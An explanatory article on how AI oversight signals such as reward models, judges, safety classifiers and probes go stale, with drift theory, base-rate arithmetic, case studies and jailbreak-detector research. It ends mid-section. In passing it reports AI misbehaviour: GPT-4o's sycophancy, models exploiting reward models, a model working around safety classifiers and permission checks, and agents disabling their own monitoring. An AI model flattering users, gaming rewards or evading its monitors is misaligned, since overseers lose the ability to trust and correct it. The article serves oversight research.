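# How oversight signals for deployed AI systems go stale, and how to keep them current

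## What is an oversight signal, and how does it go stale?

An oversight signal is a score, label or alarm that people use to train, judge or restrain an AI system. An overseer is the person or, more often, the software that produces the signal. Developers need automated overseers because a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents) produces far more text and actions than people could review. They fit the overseer to a batch of human judgements, check that it agrees with them, and deploy it.

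But those judgements date from a particular time. Users start asking for new things, facts change, companies rewrite their policies, and developers keep replacing the supervised model. An overseer that agreed with people in March can disagree with them in October without crashing or logging an error. Its signal has then gone stale, which means it has become less accurate because something changed after its makers calibrated it.

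### Five kinds of overseer

A reward model gives an output a numerical score. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers, such as two explanations of a tax form, ask which is better, and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. They then train another model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is the main use of reward models, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates it to around 2022. Developers also use reward models after training, to pick the best of several candidate answers.

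A judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs by following written instructions. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had judges score e-commerce chatbot conversations for bias, toxicity and misplaced personalization, and compared the scores with people's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Judges are mostly used for evaluation, before and after release. They can also supply the reward in training for tasks that have no answer key.

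Safety classifiers sort text into what a policy allows and what it forbids. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes several that Anthropic put in front of its model Claude Fable 5 to flag live requests about subjects including cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI also uses safety classifiers earlier, to help keep harmful material out of the training data, according to its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

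A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Google DeepMind runs probes on public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain how they built them in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the compute needed for live monitoring, whereas a second language model reading every conversation could double it.

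Human reviewers read cases themselves. They supply the comparisons used to train a reward model and the ratings a judge should match, and they recheck alarms in live monitoring. For *PreAct-Bench* (2026), reviewers read the opening steps of an AI agent's work and rated how likely it was to end in something unethical. They agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This matters because every automated overseer is measured against human labels.

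### A definition of staleness

Write $h$ for the overseer, $x$ for whatever it reads, $y$ for the right answer, and $p_t(x,y)$ for the mix of cases and right answers at time $t$. Pick a penalty $\ell$ for mistakes. The overseer's expected error at time $t$ is

$$R_t(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_t}\big[\ell(h(x),\,y)\big].$$

An overseer fitted at time 0 is stale at time $t$ if $R_t(h) > R_0(h)$. For a classifier, $\ell$ might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Kleinkop and colleagues use the distance between the judge's score and the average of three human ratings. They call a fixed judge's declining agreement with the intended human policy "judge drift".

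The baseline $R_0$ should come from cases that were not used in fitting and that resemble real traffic at time 0. Otherwise, a gap that existed on the first day will look like staleness. Test sets often differ from traffic on purpose. For example, OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Even a good baseline goes out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that recent evaluations of language models predict their later performance better than scores pooled over all dates, and an overseer's measured accuracy is presumably the same kind of forecast.

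A refresh cannot always undo the whole rise in error. Cases may have become harder, so that even a newly fitted overseer would do worse than the old one did at time 0. If $h_t^*$ is the best overseer anyone could fit to the data of time $t$, the recoverable part of the error is $R_t(h) - R_t(h_t^*)$.

An oversight signal can go stale when any of four things changes. The inputs change when users bring new tasks, new slang or longer documents. The right answers change when facts do (who the prime minister is) or when people revise a standard, such as what counts as harassment. The supervised model changes when its developer trains it further or releases a successor. The overseer can also change. A company that rents its judge model from a provider may get a new version under the old name, and human reviewers get tired, get new guidelines or leave.

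A change in the supervised model is easy to miss because it reaches the overseer disguised as a change in inputs. Suppose a judge reads a request $u$ together with the model's output $o$. Then

$$p_t(x) = p_t(u)\,\pi_t(o \mid u),$$

where $\pi_t$ is the supervised model. Users can send exactly the same requests as last year and the judge will still face unfamiliar text if $\pi_t$ is new. Outputs may matter more than requests here. Levine and others, whose experiment Liu and colleagues report, measured a reward model at 72.3% accuracy on familiar material. Translating the prompts into other languages cost it about two points; swapping some words in the responses for random ones took it down to 65.69%. Random words are a crude stand-in for a new model, so this shows sensitivity and says little about the size of the loss in practice.

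### Kinds of shift

Statisticians classify shifts in data by which part of $p(x,y)$ changes. In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not, so different texts arrive but the correct verdict on any given text stays the same. Kramár and colleagues found this problem with the Gemini probes. Existing probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though a request for attack code is just as harmful in a long prompt as in a short one.

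In label shift, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x \mid y)$ does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still used in January during an outbreak. Many more patients have pneumonia in January, but it looks the same on an X-ray. The equivalent for an overseer is that harmful requests become more or less common but keep their usual form.

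Concept drift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the right answer for a given input. For example, if an online shop decides that its chatbot may no longer mention a customer's past purchases, a reply that mentions them may now deserve a 2 instead of a 5. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports the view that this is the hardest type of drift and explains that, without the labels, the data can look identical before and after the change. Detecting it typically requires newly labelled cases.

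Researchers use drift terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in $p(x,y)$, and *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists the competing names in a table. The narrower sense, a change in $p(y \mid x)$, is more useful for oversight because a new standard calls for new labels, while a change in traffic may only call for a new threshold.

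Even the narrow definitions of label shift and concept drift overlap. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic, so $p(y \mid x)$ goes up although nobody has redefined the disease. Strictly speaking, label shift therefore counts as concept drift whenever the input leaves the label uncertain. A practical way to distinguish them is to ask whether someone who knew everything about the case would now give a different verdict. If so, the facts or the standard changed; otherwise, only the odds did.

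Lipton and colleagues also repeat the observation that covariate shift suits problems where the input causes the label, while label shift suits problems where the label causes the input. A toxicity rating follows from the text, whereas a user's malicious intent comes before the text and shapes it. By that logic, an overseer that tries to detect intent is more exposed to label shift than one that rates toxicity.

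Any of these changes can be sudden, as when a new policy takes effect on a Monday. In gradual drift, the old and new regimes coexist while a growing share of cases comes from the new one, as when users move to a new version of an app. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) measures the width of a drift as $w = d_e - d_s$, its end minus its start, so sudden drift has width zero. It distinguishes gradual drift from incremental drift, where a single regime changes continuously, as slang does. In recurring drift, an old regime returns. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as an example, and a homework assistant's exam-time traffic would be another. According to Lu and colleagues, handling recurring drift mostly means finding the earlier regime that fits best, which is a reason to archive an old overseer instead of overwriting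 it.

### Thresholds, error rates and calibration

Most classifiers and probes produce a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some monitors score safety instead of harm, as in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), and raise the alarm when the score falls below the threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports a miss rate, which is one minus the true-positive rate. Lowering the threshold on a harm score can raise both rates but cannot lower either. The overseer's operating point is the pair of rates at the chosen threshold.

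Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data by minimizing a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, with the most weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. Because a threshold is fitted to data, it can go stale on its own. Developers also change thresholds deliberately. OpenAI took what it calls a more conservative approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. They also interfere with some harmless users, who can retry on a less capable model. After a change like that, a jump in blocks is not evidence that attacks have become more common.

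AUROC is the chance that a scoring system gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers like AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but this also means it can stay the same when a threshold goes stale. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3.97 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the AUROC is 0.998. If an update to the supervised model then raises every score by 1, the false-positive rate rises to 9%. If the update instead lowers every score by 1, the monitor misses 26% of harmful cases, up from 5%. The AUROC is still 0.998 in both cases because the ranking hasn't changed.

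A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 80% of the cases that score 0.8 are harmful. (People also use "calibrate" to mean fitting an overseer's threshold or instructions to human labels.) Some overseers' scores were never calibrated. As Liu and colleagues note, the usual training objective for reward models constrains only the differences between scores, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningful only when compared with the reward for another answer to the same question. A calibrated score can also become miscalibrated while still ranking cases perfectly, and label shift is the standard cause.

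### A monitor that gets worse without changing

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful cases and flags 1% of harmless ones, and harmful cases fall from 1% of traffic to 0.1%. A million cases then include 1,000 harmful ones, down from 10,000, and the monitor catches 950 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless cases, which is 9,990 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls from about 49% to about 9%.

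| Harmful share of traffic | Harmful cases caught, per million | False alarms, per million | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The monitor is 95 times as likely to raise an alarm for a harmful case as for a harmless one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 95. That factor stays the same when the starting odds change, so odds of 1 to 99 become 95 to 99, and odds of 1 to 999 become 95 to 999.

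The monitor's overall error rate falls slightly, from 1.04% to 1.00%, because harmful cases were the ones it got wrong most often. With a penalty of 1 for every mistake, the monitor would not count as stale under the definition. But the staff who work through the alarms care about the share that are false, which has risen from 51% to 91%. So the penalty has to match how people use the signal.

The example assumes pure label shift. Lipton and colleagues prove that under this assumption a fixed classifier's error rates within each class cannot change, so the 95% and the 1% stay the same. Real traffic may not meet this assumption. If harmful requests became rarer because clumsy attackers gave up, the remaining ones are probably better disguised, and the true-positive rate falls too.

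Published precision figures for AI monitors mostly assume that harm is fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* calculates that a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in 44% of its flags at a base rate of 8%. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of how well monitors spot misbehaving agents, the best judge had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate, so 60% of its alerts were right when 8.1% of cases were harmful. *StepShield* calls that base rate realistic. The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* comes from malicious requests by users, which a footnote in the benchmark describes as only a proxy for misbehaviour by models. Misbehaviour by models can be far rarer. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The monitoring may have missed some cases, but even at ten times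 that rate, fewer than 2% of the *StepShield* judge's alerts would be right.

Raising the threshold helps, but it also misses more harmful cases. When 0.1% of cases are harmful, getting back to 49% precision requires a false-positive rate of about 0.1% with no loss of true positives. With the bell curves used above, a threshold strict enough to reach that false-positive rate catches only 81% of harmful cases, and precision is around 45%.

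### Faulty overseers and exploited ones

People often call an overseer stale when it was wrong from the start. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or admit ignorance, using rewards from a judge. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model that learned from it refused 98% of new questions of that kind, but neither its overall accuracy nor its overall refusal rate revealed the problem. The model still knew the capitals, since it got 94% of them right when "I don't know" was blocked. The capitals of former states don't change, so this wasn't drift, and refitting the judge to newer data would not help unless the new labels happened to cover the same blind spot. Testing an overseer on carefully labeled cases from time 0 can distinguish the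 two problems, because an overseer that is merely stale still does well on them.

Exploitation is harder to separate from staleness. A model trained against a reward model will drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, such as long and confident answers, whether or not people like the result. The reward model had that weakness at time 0, but hardly any outputs exposed it, so $R_0$ was low. Training then shifts $p_t(x)$ towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. By the formula this is staleness, since a fixed overseer's expected error has risen because its inputs changed. Liu and colleagues also describe the two together, writing that as the supervised model improves, its responses shift, and the reward model may become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. Attackers who keep rewording a request until a safety classifier lets it through have much the same effect.

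Exploitation differs from ordinary drift in its cause. Ordinary drift happens when users and events change the inputs, and the overseer judges only some of the new inputs poorly. Exploitation happens when training against the overseer pushes a model toward outputs the overseer misjudges, so even a small change in outputs can make the overseer much less accurate. One way to distinguish the two is to have people label recent outputs from a comparable model that never trained against the overseer. If the overseer does well on those outputs but badly on outputs from the model that did train against it, exploitation is the more likely explanation.

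## Which failures in deployed systems show stale oversight?

Few organisations have published an account of an AI overseer going stale, so most of the evidence from real deployments comes from other fields. Four of the five cases below involve ordinary prediction systems: a hospital risk score, a flu tracker, a sepsis alarm and a house-price model. They are useful comparisons because in each case people fitted a model to data from one period and acted on its output in another. Only OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, involved signals people used to train and check an AI system.

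Two of the five cases clearly fit the definition of staleness.

| Case | How long the fault went unseen | Who noticed | Response | Stale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs risk score, from early 2020 | Nearly three years | Researchers, in retrospect | No direct fix reported | Clearly |
| Google Flu Trends, from August 2011 | 18 months | Outsiders comparing it with official figures | Google adjusted it in October 2013 | Clearly |
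| Sepsis alerts, spring 2020 | Three to four weeks | Nurses | One hospital paused the alerts | Probably, but nobody measured it |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About two days after release | OpenAI staff, partly from user feedback | OpenAI restored the old version | Mostly a gap in coverage |
| Zillow's house prices, 2021 | Months | Zillow and stock analysts | Zillow closed the business | Unclear, and often cited wrongly |

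### The Veterans Affairs risk score

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) scores more than five million patients on their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Developers fitted version 2.5 of the score to health records from 2016, and the VA put it into use in January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) recomputed the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked which patients had gone into hospital or died by the following March. It counted the top-scoring 10% as high-risk, a cut-off that several VA programmes use. The share of high-risk patients who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% in the 2016 group to 14.3% in the 2020 group.

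The model's age doesn't explain the drop. Precision was still about 18.4% for the December 2018 scores, when the training data were already two years old. It fell to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores and to 14.3% a year later. Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the pandemic fits the second fall better than the first, larger one, because the 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when it was only beginning to affect American hospitals.

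Most of the loss follows from a fall in the base rate. The share of patients who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, but the score still flagged 10% of all patients because it ranks them against each other. Even if the score had caught the same proportion of those who were hospitalized or died as in 2016, about 48.4%, its precision would have fallen to 14.4%, almost exactly what the researchers measured. They also found that many of the model's inputs, such as office visits and telehealth use, had shifted, but retraining the model without those inputs did not reduce the drift.

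Whether this counts as staleness therefore depends on the penalty, as in the monitor example earlier. The score put 10.11% of patients on the wrong side of the cut-off in both the first year and the last, so a penalty on total errors alone would show no change. But the VA uses the score to decide who needs extra attention, and the signal had gone stale for that use because by the end there were about 18,000 more false positives than the original false-positive rate would have produced. A newly fitted model might not have done much better, since the old one still ranked patients about as well as before (its AUROC was stable).

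The usual summary figures did not show all this. Accuracy and AUROC barely moved, and the number of flags couldn't rise because the cut-off was a percentile. Kolla and colleagues also recalculated a quality measure based on one the VA uses, the share of high-risk patients who had a palliative care visit. It barely changed, from 2.9% for 2018 to 2.8% for 2020, but false positives among the patients who had those visits rose from 61% to 69%. The team started its analysis in January 2023 and published it in August 2025.

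### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and kept the terms that matched best. From August 2011 to September 2013, the tracker's estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In the 2012–13 season, it reached more than double the CDC's figure. The CDC published its own figures throughout, usually about two weeks late, but the problem became widely known only when the journal *Nature* reported it in February 2013.

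The most likely cause of the overestimates was two changes Google made to its search engine. In June 2011 the company reported that it had started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes would increase flu-related searches even if flu cases didn't rise. The tracker's errors also rose and fell with searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold, the kind of searches Google had begun to prompt. Alarming news coverage, the common explanation at the time, may also have led more people to search, but it can't easily explain two years of overestimates, and the model had handled earlier flu scares.

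Comparison with official figures clearly shows that the tracker went stale. The cause is less certain, because Google never published its list of search terms and outsiders couldn't rerun the model. Even in 2010, the tracker was hardly more accurate than a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures. By 2011–13 it was much less accurate than such a projection, and combining it with the CDC's figures would have cut its average error by about half.

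People also cite the tracker's earlier failure to detect the 2009 swine flu epidemic. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, list this as an example of dataset shift, their term for a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it meets in use. But it looks more like a fault that was there from the start. The original model had partly learned to detect winter because there were so many search terms and so few data points. Its engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu. An epidemic outside the usual season exposed the weakness. Google then updated the model, and the updated version is the one that went stale.

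Google announced further changes to Google Flu Trends in October 2013, but they don't seem to have been enough. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues cite their own evaluation of the 2013–14 season, titled "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick".

### Sepsis alerts during COVID-19

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, from the software company Epic Systems, to warn staff about patients who may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the university's hospital used an alert threshold of 6.

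In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were far too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

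Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a rise in alerts does not necessarily mean that it fell. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the cancellations had removed only patients who would never have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts a day would have covered 14% of the remaining patients. The cancellations would not explain the additional 410 alerts a day, but severely ill COVID-19 patients could, whether those alerts were right or wrong.

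Finlayson and colleagues are more definite. They call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, so their account deserves some weight, although they give no error rates. If they are right, the alerts had gone stale because a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection now often meant a virus, even though the definition of bacterial sepsis had not changed. Even correct alerts may have become less useful, since many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

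Some articles confuse this episode with an earlier finding about the same model. Michigan researchers tested it on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* partly attributes this result to the pandemic, which can't be right because the stays came before it. A review of AI in healthcare, *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems*, attributes it to a mismatch between the patients in the developer's data and those at the hospital. Such a mismatch exists from the first day of use, so it isn't staleness. The finding also means that the signal was already poor at Michigan before anything changed in 2020.

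### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI trains the models in ChatGPT with several reward signals. For a GPT-4o update released on 24 and 25 April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's staff monitored early use over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

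*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports OpenAI's early assessment that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The changes reduced the primary signal's influence, but nothing in this account suggests that it had become less accurate. The thumbs ratings hadn't deteriorated either, because users had presumably tended to reward agreeable answers from the start.

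OpenAI's checks before release failed because they had never included a test for sycophancy, not because an existing test had gone stale. The other tests and a small user trial gave good results. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in the trial liked it.

One part of the story does resemble staleness. OpenAI writes that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. Tests that ignore sycophancy might measure a model's behavior fairly well when people mostly ask about code, but much less accurately once many of them ask about their marriages. That would be staleness through covariate shift, but OpenAI gives no figures for the change in use, so the size of this effect is unknown. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, blames too much attention to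 short-term feedback.

On this evidence, GPT-4o mainly illustrates a gap in test coverage. Rerunning the old tests on newer conversations would not have revealed sycophancy unless someone had also decided to look for it. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch.

### Zillow's house prices

The US property website Zillow started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. Its profit depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow (2021) told investors on 2 November 2021 that it was closing the business because its forecasting errors had been far more volatile than it had thought possible. Its margin on homes had been 5.76% in the second quarter, and it expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. That day it also wrote down the homes it owned by about $304 million.

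Writers on machine learning often cite Zillow as an example of a model that failed because its market changed. Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021) show the change for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, where Zillow seems to have been most active. Annual growth in the number of sales had dropped from 48% in May 2021 to about 3%. A model fitted to a booming market could easily lead Zillow to pay too much in a cooling one.

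But Zillow's managers may have paid more for homes than the model's price. Investors who sued the company allege that it started "Project Ketchup" to catch up with competitors, and that managers then added up to 7% to the algorithm's offers. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington describes these allegations in its *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. An extra 7% on every home would by itself be as large as the worst loss Zillow expected for the fourth quarter, though 7% was the maximum and the average may have been much lower.

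The investors also allege that Zillow cut the work and the rates it offered contractors, many of whom then turned down the jobs. Unrenovated homes piled up. Even a correct forecast of a house's price in three months can lead to a loss if the house isn't ready to sell by then.

These explanations emerged slowly. On 18 October Zillow blamed its pause in buying on the renovation backlog, and it didn't emphasize forecasting until two weeks later. By its own account, it first disclosed the manual price increases on 9 and 17 November, after it had announced the closure, according to *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruling that allowed the investors' suit to continue as a class action. The first news stories about the closure could therefore hardly have mentioned the increases. Zillow has since agreed to pay 212.5 million dollars to settle the suit, according to Law360's *Zillow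 To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*, so a trial is unlikely to establish how much the price increases mattered.

Zillow's own explanation isn't clear evidence of staleness either. Its chief executive told investors that the errors had gone in both directions, and that the company hadn't thought such a market possible when it started. This suggests that Zillow had tested the model on calmer years and overestimated its accuracy from the beginning. Settling the question would require comparing the model's unadjusted forecasts with sale prices over several years, which neither Zillow's statements nor the court rulings do.

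### What the clear cases share

The VA score and Google Flu Trends stayed almost unchanged while the conditions around them changed. The VA kept its coefficients from 2016, and Google left its tracker largely alone from 2009 to 2013. Both systems kept producing plausible numbers, so users could not have told from a list of high-risk patients or a chart of flu levels that the systems had become less reliable.

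These cases are clear because the right answers also arrived regularly from other sources, CDC reports for Google and hospital and death records for the VA. Routine comparison with those sources would have been enough to catch either fault, even without the statistical detectors covered in a later section. Google's errors were so persistent that one week's error helped predict the next. The VA's precision fell by nearly three percentage points in one year, in a group of more than half a million flagged patients.

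AI overseers rarely have such a check, because no agency publishes a count two weeks later of the harmful requests a safety classifier let through. A developer has to pay people to label a sample of cases, and if harm is rare, the sample may contain very little of it.

The quick discoveries came instead from errors that bothered people. Nurses had to respond to the extra sepsis alerts, and ChatGPT's users could see the flattery for themselves. A monitor that starts to miss things makes less work for its staff, so they have no reason to complain. Between the last two years of the VA study, the share of hospitalisations and deaths that the score caught may have slipped from 50.2% to 48.0%, a drop equal to about 3,500 patients, though the uncertainty range includes no change. A doctor in one clinic could not have noticed a difference that small.

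### Why the public record is thin

Each of these failures became public through an unusual route. Academics had access to the VA's records, anyone could compare Google's flu estimates with the CDC's, investors sued Zillow, and OpenAI had to explain a fault its users had already seen. An error inside a company's private monitoring system would probably never become public in any of these ways.

Much of the medical evidence also depends on a few people. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the Michigan committee, co-wrote both the alert count and the letter by Finlayson and colleagues. Two of the VA study's researchers had previously worked on *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), which examined a tool for choosing which patients to talk to about their future care. Hospitals without researchers like these may have had similar failures without publishing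 them.

Software changes probably cause hidden cases of stale oversight. Finlayson and colleagues warn that a routine update to a patient-record system can change what a variable means and give a model the wrong inputs, but they don't name a hospital where this happened. AI developers constantly replace models and rebuild their tools, yet public reports of a monitor lapsing after a migration or model update are hard to find. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported OpenAI's admission that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during their work, which is tampering rather than staleness.

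These five cases can't show how common stale oversight is, because they are a small selection of the failures that someone noticed and chose, or was forced, to publish. None of them includes a measurement of how much accuracy a reward model, judge, safety classifier or probe lost while overseeing a deployed language model. Existing measurements of such losses come from benchmarks and experiments.

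## How quickly do classifiers and answer keys fall behind?

Developers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by training it on some labelled examples and testing it on the rest. If they split the examples at random, the training and test data come from the same months, and the result only shows how well the classifier would do if nothing changed. To measure ageing, they have to split by date, so that every training example is older than every test example.

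Malware detectors can perform much worse on apps newer than those they were trained on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known detectors of malicious Android apps on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. It measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the true-positive rate). When the apps were split randomly into training and test sets, the detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

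Random splits overstate a detector's accuracy because malware comes in families of near-copies. A random split puts a few members of almost every family into the training data, so most test cases have a close relative there. In real use, new families keep appearing.

Ageing may not explain the whole gap, because the random splits also drew training data from all three years instead of one, which gave the detectors more to learn from. But when Pendlebury and colleagues tested how well the detectors caught malware older than the training data, the scores were 0.76 and 0.49, which suggests that newer malware is harder for an old detector to catch.

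*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the same work, repeated the test on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. One of the original detectors fell from 0.85 to 0.47. A neural network that reads the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36, although the earlier work had suggested that neural networks might age better.

A fair test needs more than a split by date. Kan and colleagues also require harmless and malicious apps to come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones by the Android functions they use. The test data must also contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10%. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, the detector that had scored 0.58 on later apps scored 0.94, which made it look as if it had hardly aged.

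To compare detectors by a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced AUT, short for "area under time". If $f(k)$ is a detector's score in the $k$-th of $N$ test periods, then

$$\mathrm{AUT}(f,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(k)+f(k+1)}{2}.$$

Area under time (AUT) is the average height of the curve that shows a detector's score over time. Detectors that keep scoring well get a high AUT, but AUT doesn't isolate decay. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive periods has the same AUT, 0.7, as one that scores 0.7 every time. Someone deciding when to refresh an overseer therefore needs the whole curve.

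### Losses in other fields

Malware authors, like people who attack safety classifiers, change their methods partly to evade detection. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) studied slower changes that mostly happen without an adversary. They trained models on the earlier part of each of five datasets, then compared the models' scores on held-out examples from the same years with their scores on later examples.

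| Task | Years covered | Score on training years | Score on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of pupils in school yearbook photos | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 2008–2019 | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of a news story, from its headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
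| Field of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The drops average 11.5 points. (The abstract gives an average of 20%, which is more than these figures produce even as a proportion of the starting score.) These drops are weak evidence of how common ageing is, because Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which performance fell substantially.

The loss also doesn't always grow with time. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from the early 1990s than on photos from the early 1980s, presumably because of hairstyles. So an overseer's age alone is a poor guide to how stale it is.

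Yao and colleagues also compared 13 training methods, many of them designed to cope with changing data, and none consistently beat ordinary training. They note similar results on WILDS, an earlier collection of ten datasets that mainly tests changes of place or population, such as a new hospital, rather than time.

Newer benchmarks cover longer periods. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 1,380 malware families. *McNdroid* (2026) covers 12 years and reports that long-term changes in malware make detectors less reliable and hamper methods meant to adapt them. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.46% accurate on apps from 2017 but 61.50% accurate on apps from 2021.

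*Moirae* also presents an alternative, a system of AI agents that run each app and judge its behaviour without training on labelled apps. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% throughout, although by 2021 it caught only about 77% of the malware. The comparison with the older detectors may not be fair, because the language models inside a 2026 system were probably trained on a good deal of text about malware from 2017 to 2021, while the older detectors were trained on nothing from those years. A fair test of whether this approach avoids ageing would use apps newer than the language models.

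### A jailbreak detector over ten months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how quickly a safety classifier for a language model falls behind. The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training) and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector, a small language model (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters), on the first month of data.

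The detector's 28-day average miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the remaining nine months. That drop in performance is small compared with those in the malware studies, but by the end the detector was missing more than 25 times as many attacks.

Piet and colleagues then tried retraining the detector every week on its own labels. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new prompts and added them to the training data. Nobody checked any labels after the first month. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at two operating points.

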